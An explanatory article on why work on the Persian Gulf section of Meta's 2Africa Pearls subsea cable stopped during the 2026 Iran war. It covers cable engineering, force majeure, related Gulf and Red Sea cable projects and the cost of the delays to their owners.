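# The halt of Meta's 2Africa cable in the Persian Gulf during the 2026 Iran war

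## The cable, the Gulf and the war

2Africa is a subsea internet cable about 45,000 km long. A consortium that includes Meta is building it around Africa, with branches to Europe, the Persian Gulf and South Asia. The owners call the Gulf and South Asian branch Pearls. In March 2026, work on the Gulf section of Pearls stopped because of the war between Iran, the United States and Israel, according to heise online's *Submarine cable system 2Africa*.

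The halt did not cut off any users because the Gulf section had not yet entered service. The greater concern is the cables that already carry the Gulf's traffic through the same waters, because a ship that cannot safely lay a new cable there probably cannot safely repair an old one either. Submarine cables carry over 99 per cent of data traffic between continents, according to the *Report of the Working Groups* (2026) from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. Satellites cannot take over at that scale. They provide 0.37 per cent of the international capacity of the United States, according to a regulator's figure cited in *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions* by the research firm TeleGeography.

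### How a cable system works

The cable is thin, with a diameter of 17 to 21 mm according to *Submarine cables and marine biodiversity* (Calhoun, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025). It contains glass fibres about as wide as a human hair. Lasers at one end of each fibre send pulses of light to receivers at the other. The fibres work in pairs, one for each direction, and the cable's capacity is the combined capacity of its pairs.

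Light weakens as it travels, so long cables need repeaters, which are amplifiers in pressure-resistant housings placed at intervals along the seabed. SubTel Forum's industry guide *How Submarine Fiber-Optic Cables Work* explains that equipment on shore powers the repeaters through a metal conductor inside the cable. When a cable serves several countries, a branching unit on the seabed splits it, sending one arm to a coast while the main line (the trunk) continues. Each arm ends at a landing station, a building near the shore that holds the power equipment and the terminals that turn data into light and back. Land networks carry the data from there.

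The length of cable laid is therefore a poor measure of how close a system is to working, because a country cannot use the thousands of kilometres already in place if its own branch stops short of the shore.

A cable's design capacity is what it could carry if its owners installed all the terminal equipment it can take. Its lit capacity is what the installed equipment can carry now, and actual traffic is lower still. TeleGeography notes that the press mostly quotes design capacity, although owners rarely buy all the equipment at the start and prefer to add it as demand grows.

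### The order of the work

A cable project begins with a desktop study, in which planners use existing data on depth, geology, fishing grounds, shipping lanes, pipelines and other cables to sketch possible routes. The owners also seek landing licences, environmental approvals, permission to use the seabed and agreements to cross other companies' cables. The rules differ from country to country, and a delay in one country can hold up the whole project. Survey ships then map the chosen corridor with echo sounders, sonar and magnetometers, and engineers use the results to settle the exact line, the type of cable for each stretch and the spacing of the repeaters. The supply contract allocates risk between the owners and the contractor, which matters when a war interrupts the work.

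Factories make and test the cable and its repeaters. Crews on the coast prepare the shore end, often with a duct under the beach, and a specialised ship lays the main length. The last step is an end-to-end test of the system. If it passes, the owners accept it and it can enter commercial service. SubTel Forum's *The Submarine Cable Lifecycle* stresses that these stages overlap, and that a ship may start from a landing point or from a branching unit and work outward.

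Calhoun and colleagues report that installers typically bury cable in water shallower than 1,500 m to protect it from anchors and fishing gear. Near the shore, the usual burial depth is 1 to 3 m, according to TeleGeography. The Persian Gulf is rarely deeper than 100 m, so installers would normally bury nearly all of a Gulf route. They use ploughs, water jets or remotely operated vehicles to do this. A ship that is towing a plough or laying cable has to keep to the surveyed line, so it cannot steer around a threat as a tanker might.

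Pearls reached these stages at different times in different countries. In Bahrain, center3 (a subsidiary of the Saudi telecoms group stc) and stc Bahrain had completed the marine survey by February 2023, according to GSMA's *center3, stc Bahrain to land the 2Africa Pearls submarine cable system* (2023). In Pakistan, crews began installing the shore end at Hawksbay, Karachi, on 1 December 2024. TechAfrica News (2025) reported plans to start laying cable in deep water there on 1 April 2025 and to open service by the last quarter of that year. By November 2025 Meta was giving 2026 as the date for all of Pearls, so at least the Pakistani end seems to have run late before the war began.

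### 2Africa and its Pearls branch

The consortium announced 2Africa in 2020. It has eight members:

- Meta
- China Mobile International
- Bayobab, part of the South African group MTN
- Orange
- center3
- Telecom Egypt
- Vodafone
- WIOCC, an African wholesale network company

Alcatel Submarine Networks (ASN), a French state-owned company, makes and installs the cable, according to Zawya's *Ooredoo to land world's largest subsea cable system*. The cable has so many owners because it is expensive. 2Africa's website describes it as the most expensive cable system ever built and presents the consortium as the cheapest way to share the financial risk.

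Meta's *Connecting Africa and the World* (November 2025) announced the completion of the core 2Africa system, although a section in the Red Sea remained unfinished. According to the article, the project took nearly six years, spanned 50 jurisdictions and used 35 offshore vessels for a total of almost 32 years of ship time. The route needed special crossings over more than 60 oil and gas pipelines.

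The full plan, including Pearls, is for 46 landing stations in 33 countries, according to WIOCC. 2Africa's home page lists landings in "at least 17 countries" so far.

The usual capacity figure is 180 terabits (trillion bits) per second, or 180 Tbit/s. WIOCC describes this as the design capacity of 16 fibre pairs on key parts of the system, which works out at 11.25 Tbit/s for each pair:

16 × 11.25 = 180 Tbit/s

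Meta's account of the western trunk, which runs from England to South Africa, does not fit that sum. It lists 8 fibre pairs at 21 Tbit/s each, which makes 168 Tbit/s, but gives the total as "up to 180 Tbps". The two accounts give roughly the same total but different numbers of fibre pairs, possibly because the number varies along the route. Meta elsewhere cites "up to 16" pairs per cable. Either way, 180 Tbit/s is a maximum for the main trunks around Africa and does not indicate what any one branch can carry.

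Facebook announced the Pearls branch on 28 September 2021, a year after the original plan and shortly before renaming itself Meta. Its *2Africa Pearls subsea cable connects Africa, Europe, and Asia* (2021) listed new landings in nine countries: Oman, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, Iraq, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and India. Facebook said the branch would raise the number of people within the system's reach from 1.2 billion to 3 billion. The increase appears to count whole national populations, and most of those people live in India and Pakistan.

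The consortium's press release of the same day named the landing cities (SubTel Forum, 2021), and a later agreement added Salalah in southern Oman. Six of the planned landings are inside the Persian Gulf: Abu Dhabi, Doha, Manama, Al Khobar, Kuwait City and Al-Faw in Iraq. The other five, Kalba on the eastern coast of the Emirates, Barka, Salalah, Karachi and Mumbai, are outside it. The only landings for Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Iraq are inside the Gulf. Saudi Arabia also has landings on the Red Sea, and the Emirates and Oman have coasts that ships can reach without entering the Gulf.

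The eight consortium members don't all seem to have the same stake in the branch. The Indian operator Airtel's announcement, published by TelecomTV as *Airtel lands the 2Africa Pearls cable in India*, names center3 and Meta as the investors in Pearls. Data Center Dynamics' *Transworld Associates to land 2Africa cable in Karachi, Pakistan* names China Mobile International and Meta as responsible for the Karachi portion.

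The capacity of Pearls is also less clear than that of the core. Airtel expects over 100 Tbit/s for India. The figure for Pakistan is 24 Tbit/s, three times the roughly 8 Tbit/s that the country drew from its seven existing cables, according to Nukta's *2Africa submarine cable lands in Pakistan*. Neither figure is a total for the branch. Reports that credit Pearls with 180 Tbit/s repeat the figure for the African trunks.

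### Two corridors on either side of Arabia

The Arabian peninsula has a narrow sea on each side. Most cables between Europe and Asia run through the one to the west, the Red Sea. They enter it from the Indian Ocean through the strait of Bab el-Mandeb and cross Egypt to reach the Mediterranean. 2Africa takes the same route, coming ashore at Ras Ghareb on Egypt's Red Sea coast. Two separate land routes carry its traffic to Port Said, and a marine link between Ras Ghareb and Suez provides a further alternative.

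The Persian Gulf lies to the east, and its only sea exit is the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. The strait is 34 km (21 miles) wide at its narrowest. A coastal state has sovereignty over its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 km) from its coast. Two territorial seas of that width would cover the whole strait at its narrowest point, so a cable through it has to cross Iranian or Omani waters.

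Subsea traffic between the Gulf states and Europe mostly has to pass through both the Gulf and the Red Sea. Data travelling by subsea cable from Kuwait to Marseille leaves through the Strait of Hormuz, rounds Arabia and then enters the Red Sea, so trouble in either place can interrupt it. Only a terrestrial route, meaning a fibre link over land, avoids both. For traffic between India and Europe, a route through the Gulf and then over land could in principle replace the Red Sea route.

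The Pearls branch runs through the Arabian Sea into the Gulf, so a signal from Doha or Kuwait would join the main ring on its Indian Ocean side. From there it could reach Europe through the Red Sea or by the far longer route around southern Africa. The consortium already has some reach into Asia without Pearls, because 2Africa interconnects with two older cables, SEA-ME-WE 5 and AAE-1. Those connections help its members sell capacity eastward, but they do not provide the missing Gulf landings.

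### The war up to December 2026

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and American bases in the Gulf states. Its Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) warned ships not to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and on 4 March Iran declared the strait closed. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade went through the strait. Tanker traffic fell almost to zero within days.

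Working vessels were in danger as well as tankers. A tug sank on 6 March with the loss of four crew, and a Qatari offshore vessel was damaged on 19 March. The IRGC also laid mines in the strait. Later in March, Iran began to let through some ships that came from countries it regarded as friendly or that paid a toll of up to $2 million.

On 8 April the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire mediated by Pakistan. Talks in Islamabad failed on 12 April, and the next day the US Navy began a blockade of Iranian ports. The blockade applied only to ships sailing to or from Iran. A cable ship bound for Qatar or Kuwait was instead hindered by Iran's closure of the strait, the mines and the risk of attack. Iran announced on 17 April that the strait was open to commercial ships, but closed it again a day later, citing the blockade. President Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on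 21 April. By then, some 2,000 ships were stuck in the Gulf.

On 17 June Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war and reopen the strait, and the US military lifted its blockade the next day. On 20 June Iran said it had closed the strait again because of Israeli strikes in Lebanon, a claim the US military denied. The truce collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked several merchant ships, and the United States reinstated the blockade on 14 July.

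In August US officials said the navy had cleared the mines from the main shipping lanes. By mid-October oil flows through the strait had recovered to about 82 per cent of their pre-war level, according to preliminary estimates. But ships continued to come under attack, with a dozen incidents in the first eleven days of October. In early December, just over nine months after the first strikes, the crisis in the strait continued and the second US blockade was still in force.

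The recovery in oil traffic is weak evidence that cable work could resume. A tanker can wait for a quiet moment and pass through the strait in hours, but a ship burying cable or connecting it to shore has to stay in the same waters for days or weeks.

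## The halt of the Gulf section in March 2026

Bloomberg reported the halt on 12 March 2026, twelve days after the first air strikes on Iran. According to its report, which Gulf Times carries, ASN had sent customers force majeure notices, formal statements that events beyond a contractor's control prevent it from performing a contract. ASN's installation ship, the Ile De Batz, had been working in the Gulf for a few months and was stuck near Dammam in Saudi Arabia. Much of the cable was already on the seabed, but ASN had not yet connected it to all the landing stations. The owners had hoped to open the section as early as 2026.

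### How good the evidence is

The account comes mainly from people Bloomberg did not name. Some were customers of ASN, who had presumably seen the notices themselves. ASN referred questions to Meta, which declined to comment. The notices are not public, so outsiders do not know their dates, their wording or which contracts they cover. Gulf Times reports that ASN is unable to fulfil its cable-related contracts in general, while BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper retelling the same report, writes of "some of its cable contracts". The narrower version is more plausible, because ASN also works in seas far from the war.

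Outsiders can roughly check the ship's position because ships broadcast it by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). VesselFinder's *ILE DE BATZ* describes a French-flagged cable layer, 140 m long and built in 2001, that arrived at Dammam on 18 February. That was ten days before the war began, so the ship did not go there to escape the first strikes. It may have called there to refuel, change crew, load equipment or wait for a permit, and then been unable to return to work. Dammam is next to Al Khobar, one of the planned landings, so the ship may have been working on the Saudi branch.

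Some later accounts misattribute the news. Mobile Europe's *ASN ceases work on 2Africa cable citing force majeure* calls it an "announcement" and pairs it with one that Meta made in November 2025, but Meta announced nothing in March. The error may come from Bloomberg's opening sentence, which describes Meta as pausing the work. Developing Telecoms' *2Africa Pearls deployment on hold as ASN cites force majeure* attributes the news of the stranded ship to ASN, but the Gulf Times text does not give ASN as the source.

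TechRadar's *Meta's massive undersea cable project has been put on hold* makes a different mistake by placing the March notices, which concerned the Persian Gulf, in the Red Sea. 2Africa also has an unfinished section in the Red Sea, which Bloomberg's *Google, Meta Delay Red Sea Cables as Security Risks Rattle Plans* (2025) covered four months earlier, but that halt began before the war with Iran and had other causes.

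### What a force majeure notice changes

Force majeure frees a party from liability when an extraordinary event outside its control makes it impossible to fulfil a contract, as TechSpot explains. The contract between ASN and the owners of Pearls is confidential, but force majeure clauses usually affect deadlines, payment and liability.

The contract stays in force, and the contractor's deadline moves back by roughly the time lost to the event. Large construction contracts often require the contractor to pay a daily sum for finishing late, but a valid notice stops that sum from accumulating for as long as the event prevents the work.

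The buyer normally still owes money for stages that the contractor has completed, such as cable already made or laid, but not for stages that the contractor has not reached. Contracts differ on who pays for the idle ship and its crew. Some leave the cost with the contractor, and others require the buyer to pay part of it, particularly when the cause is war. Keeping an installation ship waiting is expensive, so this term could matter a good deal to both sides.

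The protection from liability covers only failures that the event caused, and Pearls was already late before the war. An April 2022 entry in the consortium's timeline, 2Africa (2025), gives 2024 as the completion date for all 46 landings, and TRENDS MENA reported a plan to land the cable at Al Khobar in 2024. A notice sent in 2026 could not excuse those earlier delays, although it isn't clear whether ASN, the owners or slow permits caused them.

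Many contracts allow either side to terminate if an interruption lasts more than a fixed number of months. Under Article 1218 of the French Civil Code, a temporary obstacle suspends an obligation unless the resulting delay justifies ending the contract. ASN is French, but the parties to cable contracts often choose another country's law, so that rule may not apply. There is no public sign that anyone has terminated the Pearls contract.

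The notices also cover only ASN's obligations to its customers. A consortium member that has promised a local operator capacity on Pearls needs a similar clause in that agreement to excuse its own delay.

### Why a cable ship cannot work in a war zone

Before a ship reaches the site, it needs permits from the coastal state and, in wartime, must also coordinate with any navies in the area. Converge Digest's *Ooredoo and du Advance 720 Tbps FIG Subsea Cable Plans* cites unnamed industry reports that permitting and naval coordination both became more complicated in 2026, and that war-risk insurance premiums rose sharply. A shipowner without affordable insurance is unlikely to send out a vessel that would be hard to replace.

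Supplies were another problem. According to the 2Africa timeline, ASN makes the cable and its repeaters in Calais and Greenwich. Heavy cable would normally reach the Gulf by sea, through the Strait of Hormuz. The Ile De Batz may already have had everything it needed on board, but further deliveries were uncertain.

Once work begins, the ship is tied to the seabed by the cable it is laying. To leave in a hurry, the crew has to cut the cable, seal the end and lower it to the bottom. Someone must later find that end, lift it and join it to a new length. Alan Mauldin, a research director at TeleGeography, writes in *Navigating Hostile Waters* (2026) that a ship must stay still while it repairs a fault, which leaves it vulnerable in hostile waters. The same is true of a ship connecting a new branch, because it must also hold its position to join the cable.

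The unfinished part of Pearls included some of the most exposed work, because connecting a landing station brings people and small boats close to shore. Meta reported that shore-end operations for the core system needed more vessels than the 35 used offshore. Local crews used the shore-end vessels to pull cable ashore, guard the site and support divers. Mines and stray munitions are a particular danger to these crews because an underwater explosion can injure a diver at a distance that would be safe in the air.

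### Testing the reported cause

RCR Wireless' *War halts work on submarine cable link in the Persian Gulf* attributes the halt to both the danger to ships and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The Ile De Batz was already inside the Gulf, so the danger of attack would stop it from sailing the short distance from Dammam to Al Khobar or Manama, but the closure alone would not. The closure kept the ship from leaving and made it hard for a replacement to enter, so it probably did more to prolong the halt than to start it.

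Damage to the cable does not seem to have been a cause of the halt. Bloomberg's report describes damage as a future risk, citing a warning from Bertrand Clesca of Pioneer Consulting that ships hit by missiles could drag their anchors across cables, as had happened in the Red Sea. The report also does not link ASN's decision to the strikes on data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain.

An ordinary delay is harder to rule out as a partial cause. The project was behind schedule, and the ship had been in port for ten days when the fighting began, so some of the unfinished work might have been late anyway. But an ordinary delay would not entitle ASN to send force majeure notices or explain why other projects in the same waters also ran into trouble.

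### Sea-Me-We 6 and Fibre in Gulf

Two other new cables were due to pass through the Gulf. Sea-Me-We 6 is a 21,700 km system from Singapore to Marseille with 16 owners, including Orange, Singtel, Microsoft and Bharti Airtel, according to Submarine Cable Map's *SeaMeWe-6*. Its builder is SubCom, an American competitor of ASN. A branch runs into the Gulf as far as Bahrain. The Bahraini operator Batelco owns the branch's landings in Bahrain, Qatar, the Emirates and Oman, and calls its part of the system Al Khaleej.

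The Gulf branch of Sea-Me-We 6 became more important when the Red Sea grew too dangerous for the main line. Mauldin describes a plan to carry traffic through the Gulf to Bahrain, then over land across Saudi Arabia and on to Europe. The blog post *SMW6 RFS 2Q2026* (2025) gave a target of the second quarter of 2026 for opening this bypass, while Submarine Cable Map lists 2027 for the whole system. According to Bloomberg's report, the Gulf had been a popular substitute for the Red Sea until the war. Sea-Me-We 6 shows the weakness of that strategy, since its owners turned to the Gulf to avoid one conflict and ran into another.

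The Qatari telecoms group Ooredoo chose ASN to build its Fibre in Gulf system, which is due to connect Qatar, Oman, the Emirates, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq, according to MEED's *Firm to build Ooredoo's Gulf fibre optic network* (2025). The system is nearly 2,000 km long and costs $500 million, according to Fortune's *The Gulf wants to break free from the world's data chokepoints* (2026).

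Published capacities for Fibre in Gulf differ. MEED first reported up to 24 fibre pairs and a total of 720, but MEED's *Ooredoo signs cable landing deals with Kuwait and Iraq* (2025) gives 16 pairs and 480. Both articles give the unit as terabytes per second, apparently in error for terabits. The two totals imply the same capacity per pair:

720 ÷ 24 = 480 ÷ 16 = 30 Tbit/s

The disagreement is therefore about the number of pairs. By May 2026 the companies were using the larger figure.

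| | Pearls, Gulf section | Sea-Me-We 6, Gulf branch | Fibre in Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | center3 and Meta, as investors in Pearls | Consortium of 16; Batelco owns the Gulf landings | Ooredoo |
| Route | Through Hormuz to six landings | Through Hormuz to Bahrain, with a planned land link to Jeddah | Six Gulf Arab states and Iraq |
| Contractor | ASN | SubCom | ASN |
| Stage in March 2026 | Much of the cable laid, some landings unconnected | Landed in India; Gulf work less advanced than Pearls | Construction contract and first landing licences; no known laying |
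| Evidence of a halt | Notices described by unnamed customers | Mauldin and unnamed people | Secondary reports only |

The evidence that Sea-Me-We 6 and Fibre in Gulf stopped is weaker than the evidence for Pearls. In the Gulf Times text, Mauldin and the unnamed people say that the war had affected other Gulf projects at earlier stages, but the text names only Sea-Me-We 6. Developing Telecoms, citing Mauldin, and EnterpriseAM's *Iran war delays Meta's subsea cable plans in the Gulf* both add Fibre in Gulf, possibly from a longer version of Bloomberg's report. Mauldin's own article, published on 13 March, says more cautiously that Sea-Me-We 6 "appears to be delayed" and that Fibre in Gulf would face challenges if the conflict continued.

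Later events also cast doubt on a complete stop at Fibre in Gulf. In May 2026 Ooredoo and the Emirati operator du agreed to land the cable in the Emirates, as W.Media's *Ooredoo and du to land FIG cable in UAE* reported. In August Fortune still gave late 2027 as the completion date, the target Ooredoo had set before the war. A company can sign agreements and have cable made while ships are unable to work, so any halt may have affected only work at sea. Ooredoo may also simply not have revised its date.

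Fibre in Gulf cannot help show why work on 2Africa stopped, because ASN is building both cables. A shortage of money or ships at ASN, or unusual caution, could have stopped both. Sea-Me-We 6 is a better comparison because SubCom is building it, and such problems at ASN would not have stopped SubCom. A halt there therefore points to the sea area as the cause. The main investors are also different, since neither Meta nor center3 is an owner of Sea-Me-We 6.

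This is fair support for the reported cause, but with a large reservation, because what is known about both halts comes from the same Bloomberg report and the same analyst. SubCom may not have had a ship in the Gulf at the time, in which case "halted" could mean little more than a postponed start. The case is somewhat stronger because Mauldin told Bloomberg that repair ships, which belong to yet another operator, would not work amid active military operations either.

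### Which landings were finished

Bloomberg's report does not list the landing stations that ASN still had to connect. Total Telecom and RCR Wireless both refer to "several". Local operators' announcements provide some of this information, but companies use the word "landing" for different stages of the work, so a cable can have "landed" in a country before its other end is connected to anything. In Karachi, for example, crews installed the shore end months before deep-water laying was due to start, according to PTA, Pakistan's telecoms regulator.

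| Landing | Inside the Persian Gulf? | Latest known milestone before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Manama, Bahrain | Yes | Landed on 4 June 2025 |
| Al Khobar, Saudi Arabia | Yes | Planned for 2024; no known completion |
| Abu Dhabi, UAE | Yes | No known completion |
| Doha, Qatar | Yes | No known completion |
| Kuwait City, Kuwait | Yes | No known completion |
| Al-Faw, Iraq | Yes | No known completion |
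| Kalba, UAE | No | Apparently the landing that e& activated in February 2026 |
| Barka and Salalah, Oman | No | Landing agreement signed; no known completion |
| Karachi, Pakistan | No | Landed |
| Mumbai, India | No | Landing announced in March 2025 |

Bahrain's landing is the most clearly documented of any inside the Gulf. Crews brought the cable ashore near the Seef district on 4 June 2025 and connected it to equipment on land, according to stc (2025). The company put the investment in Pearls at $205 million and expected the cable to increase Bahrain's capacity tenfold. Bahrain cannot use that added capacity until the cable from Manama joins a working trunk that leads out of the Gulf.

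On 9 February 2026, less than three weeks before the war, the telecoms group e& announced that it had landed 2Africa in the Emirates and connected it to its SmartHub data centre. e& (2026) said this brought the cable's capacity into service locally. The announcement does not name the landing site, but e& had earlier chosen Kalba, which is outside the Gulf, according to Zawya's *e& will land world's largest subsea cable in the UAE*. If that was the site, the announcement is not evidence about the state of the planned Abu Dhabi landing or the rest of the Gulf section.

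The Indian end was also ashore by then, as Airtel (2025) had announced the Mumbai landing on 27 March 2025. In Pakistan, the deputy chief executive of Transworld, the local landing partner, said that both 2Africa and Sea-Me-We 6 had reached its facilities, according to MEA Tech Watch's *SeaMeWe-6 Subsea Cable Lands in Pakistan, Strengthening Regional Connectivity*. The Omani landings are less certain. Zawya reported an agreement to land the cable at Barka and Salalah, but such an agreement is an early step.

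Manama therefore seems to be the only one of the six landings inside the Gulf whose completion has been announced. ASN may have finished others without announcing it, and Bloomberg's statement that much of the cable was in place suggests that less work remained than the table implies. But Qatar, Kuwait and Iraq can't use the branch until a ship finishes the work there.

### What has to happen before work resumes

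A ceasefire alone would not allow cable laying to resume. Missiles that defenders shot down have left unexploded munitions in the Gulf, and Mauldin said that someone would have to survey the seabed before ships could lay cable again, according to EnterpriseAM. A plough cutting a trench in the seabed could strike a munition that a passing tanker would never touch. The US Navy's mine clearance does not remove this risk, because officials described it as covering the main shipping lanes, and the cable's branches to six coasts have to leave those lanes.

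ASN would also need a ship, valid permits and insurance. Engineers would want to test the cable already on the seabed for damage from anchors or explosions before adding to it. Crews would then have to recover any loose cable ends, join the missing lengths and complete the shore connections before the final test.

Neither ASN nor the consortium appears to have announced a return to work during the truce between April and July 2026. Danger could still explain the halt, since the strait kept closing and a contractor planning months of work needs some confidence that the calm will last. In *Iran War Threatens Strait of Hormuz Subsea Internet Cables*, the law firm Steptoe expected a long stoppage even after a peace deal. It pointed to the Red Sea, where the threat of Houthi attacks had delayed new cables since 2024.

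The later movements of the Ile De Batz are unclear. VesselFinder places it in the Persian Gulf, without a precise location, based on a signal that was 13 days old. In June a French-flagged gas carrier left through the strait, and The Jordan Times' *French tanker passes Hormuz Strait after war deal* called it the "first such French vessel" to do so since the war began. If that phrase covers all French ships, the Ile De Batz was still in the Gulf at that point, but the phrase may cover only gas carriers.

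By 28 June a French-registered container ship had also got out. It used a route near Larak Island that Iran had approved, while a United Nations plan to evacuate trapped ships remained suspended, according to The Maritime Executive's *CMA CGM Containership Uses Iranian Route Through Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The Ile De Batz may have had a similar chance to leave. If it left, it or another cable ship would have to enter the Gulf through the strait to finish Pearls.

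Meta, ASN and center3 appear to have said nothing more publicly about the Gulf section. 2Africa's undated home page still gives 2026 as the target for Pearls, and press reports in November 2026 still listed the section as under construction. With less than four weeks of the year left and no sign of a ship at work, the owners will almost certainly miss that target, and they have not announced a new date.

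## The unfinished Red Sea section and what the two gaps mean for Africa

On 17 November 2025, the day Meta announced that the core of 2Africa was complete, Bloomberg reported that a large part of the Red Sea route was missing. Meta's announcement had not mentioned the gap. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the southern Red Sea section was still unbuilt because of a "range of operational factors, regulatory concerns, and geopolitical risk".

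BusinessDay later reported that Meta had halted the work after Houthi attacks on ships and difficulties getting installation permits. The Houthis are an Iran-backed movement that controls Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and much of the country's Red Sea coast. They began attacking merchant ships in November 2023.

The causes of both gaps are well documented, but "halted" may be the wrong word for the one in the Red Sea. When ASN stopped work in the Gulf, much of the cable was already on the seabed. In the Red Sea, the consortium has yet to lay a long stretch planned for Yemeni waters, according to TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026). There is no public sign that a ship ever started on that stretch.

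### Danger and permits

Two rival authorities in Yemen claim the right to approve cable work: the internationally recognised government, which Saudi Arabia supports, and the Houthi administration in Sanaa. The United States has sanctioned the Houthis as a terrorist organisation, so a company that negotiates with them for a permit takes a legal risk. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that companies were considering asking the US Treasury for an exemption and NATO for help. Neither idea seems to have led to anything public.

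Permits may have been at least as great an obstacle as the attacks. Houthi attacks in the Red Sea fell by 84 per cent in the first eleven months of 2025, according to ACLED's *Regional power struggles fuel simmering tensions across the Red Sea* (2025), yet the section remained unbuilt. Shipowners might still have thought the area unsafe, since the Houthis attacked the merchant ship Magic Seas that July. But repairs to existing cables in the same waters also suggest that permits were a large part of the problem.

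### The cuts of 2024 and 2025

On 24 February 2024, three cables failed off Yemen: AAE-1, Europe India Gateway (EIG) and one known as both Seacom and TGN-Eurasia. TeleGeography's *What We Know (And Don't) About Multiple Cable Faults* explains that some news reports counted four because the third cable has two names. The likely cause was the Rubymar, a cargo ship that the Houthis had hit with missiles. Mauldin writes that the ship dragged its anchor for two weeks before sinking. HGC Global Communications, a Hong Kong company that uses the cables, estimated that they carried about 25 per cent of the region's traffic.

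The repair itself was a small job. Prenesh Padayachee of Seacom expected the ships to need about a week to arrive and two days for each cable, according to Insurance Journal's *Full Repairs to Damaged Red Sea Internet Cables Delayed* (2024). For three cables, that comes to about two weeks:

7 + (3 × 2) = 13 days

The repairs took about six months. By May, the recognised government had approved work on Seacom and EIG but refused a permit for AAE-1. The owners of AAE-1 included TeleYemen, which had split into two branches, one in government-held Aden and one in Sanaa. The government would not deal with the Sanaa branch, and the other owners would not accept a representative from Aden.

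The Aden branch also wanted E-Marine, the Emirati repair company, to provide a £10 million bank guarantee that it would leave AAE-1 alone while it fixed the other two cables. The telecoms ministry agreed, but the cabinet later dropped the condition. The Houthis meanwhile insisted that only they could authorise repairs.

AAE-1 was nonetheless the first of the three cables to return to service, in mid-July (Solon and Hatem, 2024). E-Marine's ship Niwa then repaired the other two, and the Houthi authorities said they had issued the permits, according to DCD. TeleGeography elsewhere gives a delay of five months, which is the wait before repairs could begin.

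The second group of failures, in early September 2025, affected SEA-ME-WE 4, IMEWE, FALCON and, for the second time, EIG. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, considered commercial shipping the probable cause, according to AP's *Commercial shipping likely cut Red Sea cables that disrupted internet access* (2025). Doug Madory of the network analysis firm Kentik said the working assumption was that one ship had dragged its anchor across all four. BusinessDay's later reference to cables damaged by "Houthi strikes in early 2025" therefore appears to have the cause and the date wrong.

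The location of the failures is less certain. An early report in Fortune (2025) placed them near Jeddah in Saudi Arabia. The industry blog post *Here We Go Again* (2025) cites three insiders who put them in Yemeni coastal waters about 100 m deep. Mauldin also discusses them as part of the trouble off Yemen. The length of the repairs fits Yemen better, because a ship working off Jeddah would not have needed Yemeni permission.

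Three of the four cables were back in service after about five months. In March 2026 Mauldin wrote that the fourth was still out of service, without naming it, and no repair seems to have been publicly reported since. Readers of *Subsea Cable Updates For Africa In 2026* (2026) discussed a post by FALCON's owner saying that the cable was working again, but the owner had apparently removed the post. FALCON may therefore be one of the three repaired cables, but the evidence is weak.

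The same blog post reports that the Houthis had been negotiating with Oman over a lasting promise not to fire on repair ships. Those talks collapsed after an Israeli air strike killed the Houthi prime minister. The repairs that followed suggest owners could still get permission case by case, but building the missing section of 2Africa would keep a ship in the area much longer than a repair would.

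### The southern Red Sea since September 2026

Conditions around the missing section have since worsened. On 11 September 2026, Houthi forces reached Perim, an island in the strait of Bab el-Mandeb, and took the town of Dhubab on the facing coast, according to MarineLink's *Houthi Forces Reach Perim Island, Raising Red Sea Shipping Threat* (2026). Ten days later they were still trying to cut the coast off from the remaining government-held areas, MarineLink's *Houthis Fight to Cut Off Red Sea After Trump Calls Off Strike* (2026) reported.

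Shippers now email a Houthi office for permission to pass through the strait, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Shippers wishing to cross Bab al-Mandab email Houthis for permits*. In mid-November the recognised government was still moving troops nearby. Arab News' *Yemeni presidency* (2026) reported that the government called the redeployment a "calculated military move".

If the Houthis keep the whole coast, cable owners may in practice need only one local authority to let a ship work safely. But the recognised government would still claim the waters, and the US sanctions would still apply. Neither Meta nor its partners appear to have announced any progress on the Red Sea section in 2026.

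### Other delayed cables and the cost to owners

At least four other new systems are waiting to cross the same waters:

- Blue-Raman, a Google-backed route between Europe and India. It avoids Egypt by crossing Israel and Jordan, but its Raman half still runs through the Red Sea.
- India Europe Xpress (IEX), another route between India and Europe.
- Africa-1, which is due to connect East Africa, the Middle East and Pakistan with Europe.
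- Sea-Me-We 6, whose owners had hoped to use the Gulf as a bypass.

Google confirmed to Bloomberg that Blue-Raman was late but gave no details. Companies involved in the other three declined to comment or did not respond. In March 2026 Mauldin said plans to complete all these systems were still on hold.

Bloomberg reports that the owners have already paid suppliers for installation and cannot earn anything from the missing routes until the cables open. Mauldin added that they have to buy capacity on other cables to meet their immediate needs. Most of those cables run through the same sea, so the owners are competing for a supply that their own projects were supposed to increase.

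Digital 9 Infrastructure, a London-listed trust, owned a share of 2Africa called EMIC-1, which DCD describes as a fibre pair on the Pearls extension. In December 2024 the trust agreed to sell it for $42 million after costs, 15 per cent below its June valuation of $49.6 million. Digital 9 Infrastructure's *Divestment of interests in EMIC-1 for 42m (c. £33m)* (2024) attributed an "indefinite delay" to conflicts in the Red Sea. So an investor in Pearls already regarded its asset as stranded more than a year before the war reached the Gulf. The sale also released the trust from a further $10 million of construction commitments that it had not yet paid.

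The same trust's sale of Aqua Comms, a subsea cable business, is better known. In January 2025 the trust agreed to sell it to EXA Infrastructure for $54 million, 28 per cent below the June 2024 valuation of $75 million. Bloomberg cites the sale as an example of the cost of the Red Sea delay, but Digital 9 Infrastructure's *Divestment of Aqua Comms for net proceeds of $48m (c.£40m)* (2025) lists three other reasons for the low price: a lack of money for expansion in Asia, falling prices on Atlantic cables and a weak market for company sales. The trust was also winding itself up, which made it harder to wait for a better offer.

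The EMIC-1 sale is therefore the better measure of what the delay cost. Before transaction costs, the discount was only about 10 per cent:

(49.6 − 44.6) ÷ 49.6 ≈ 10 per cent

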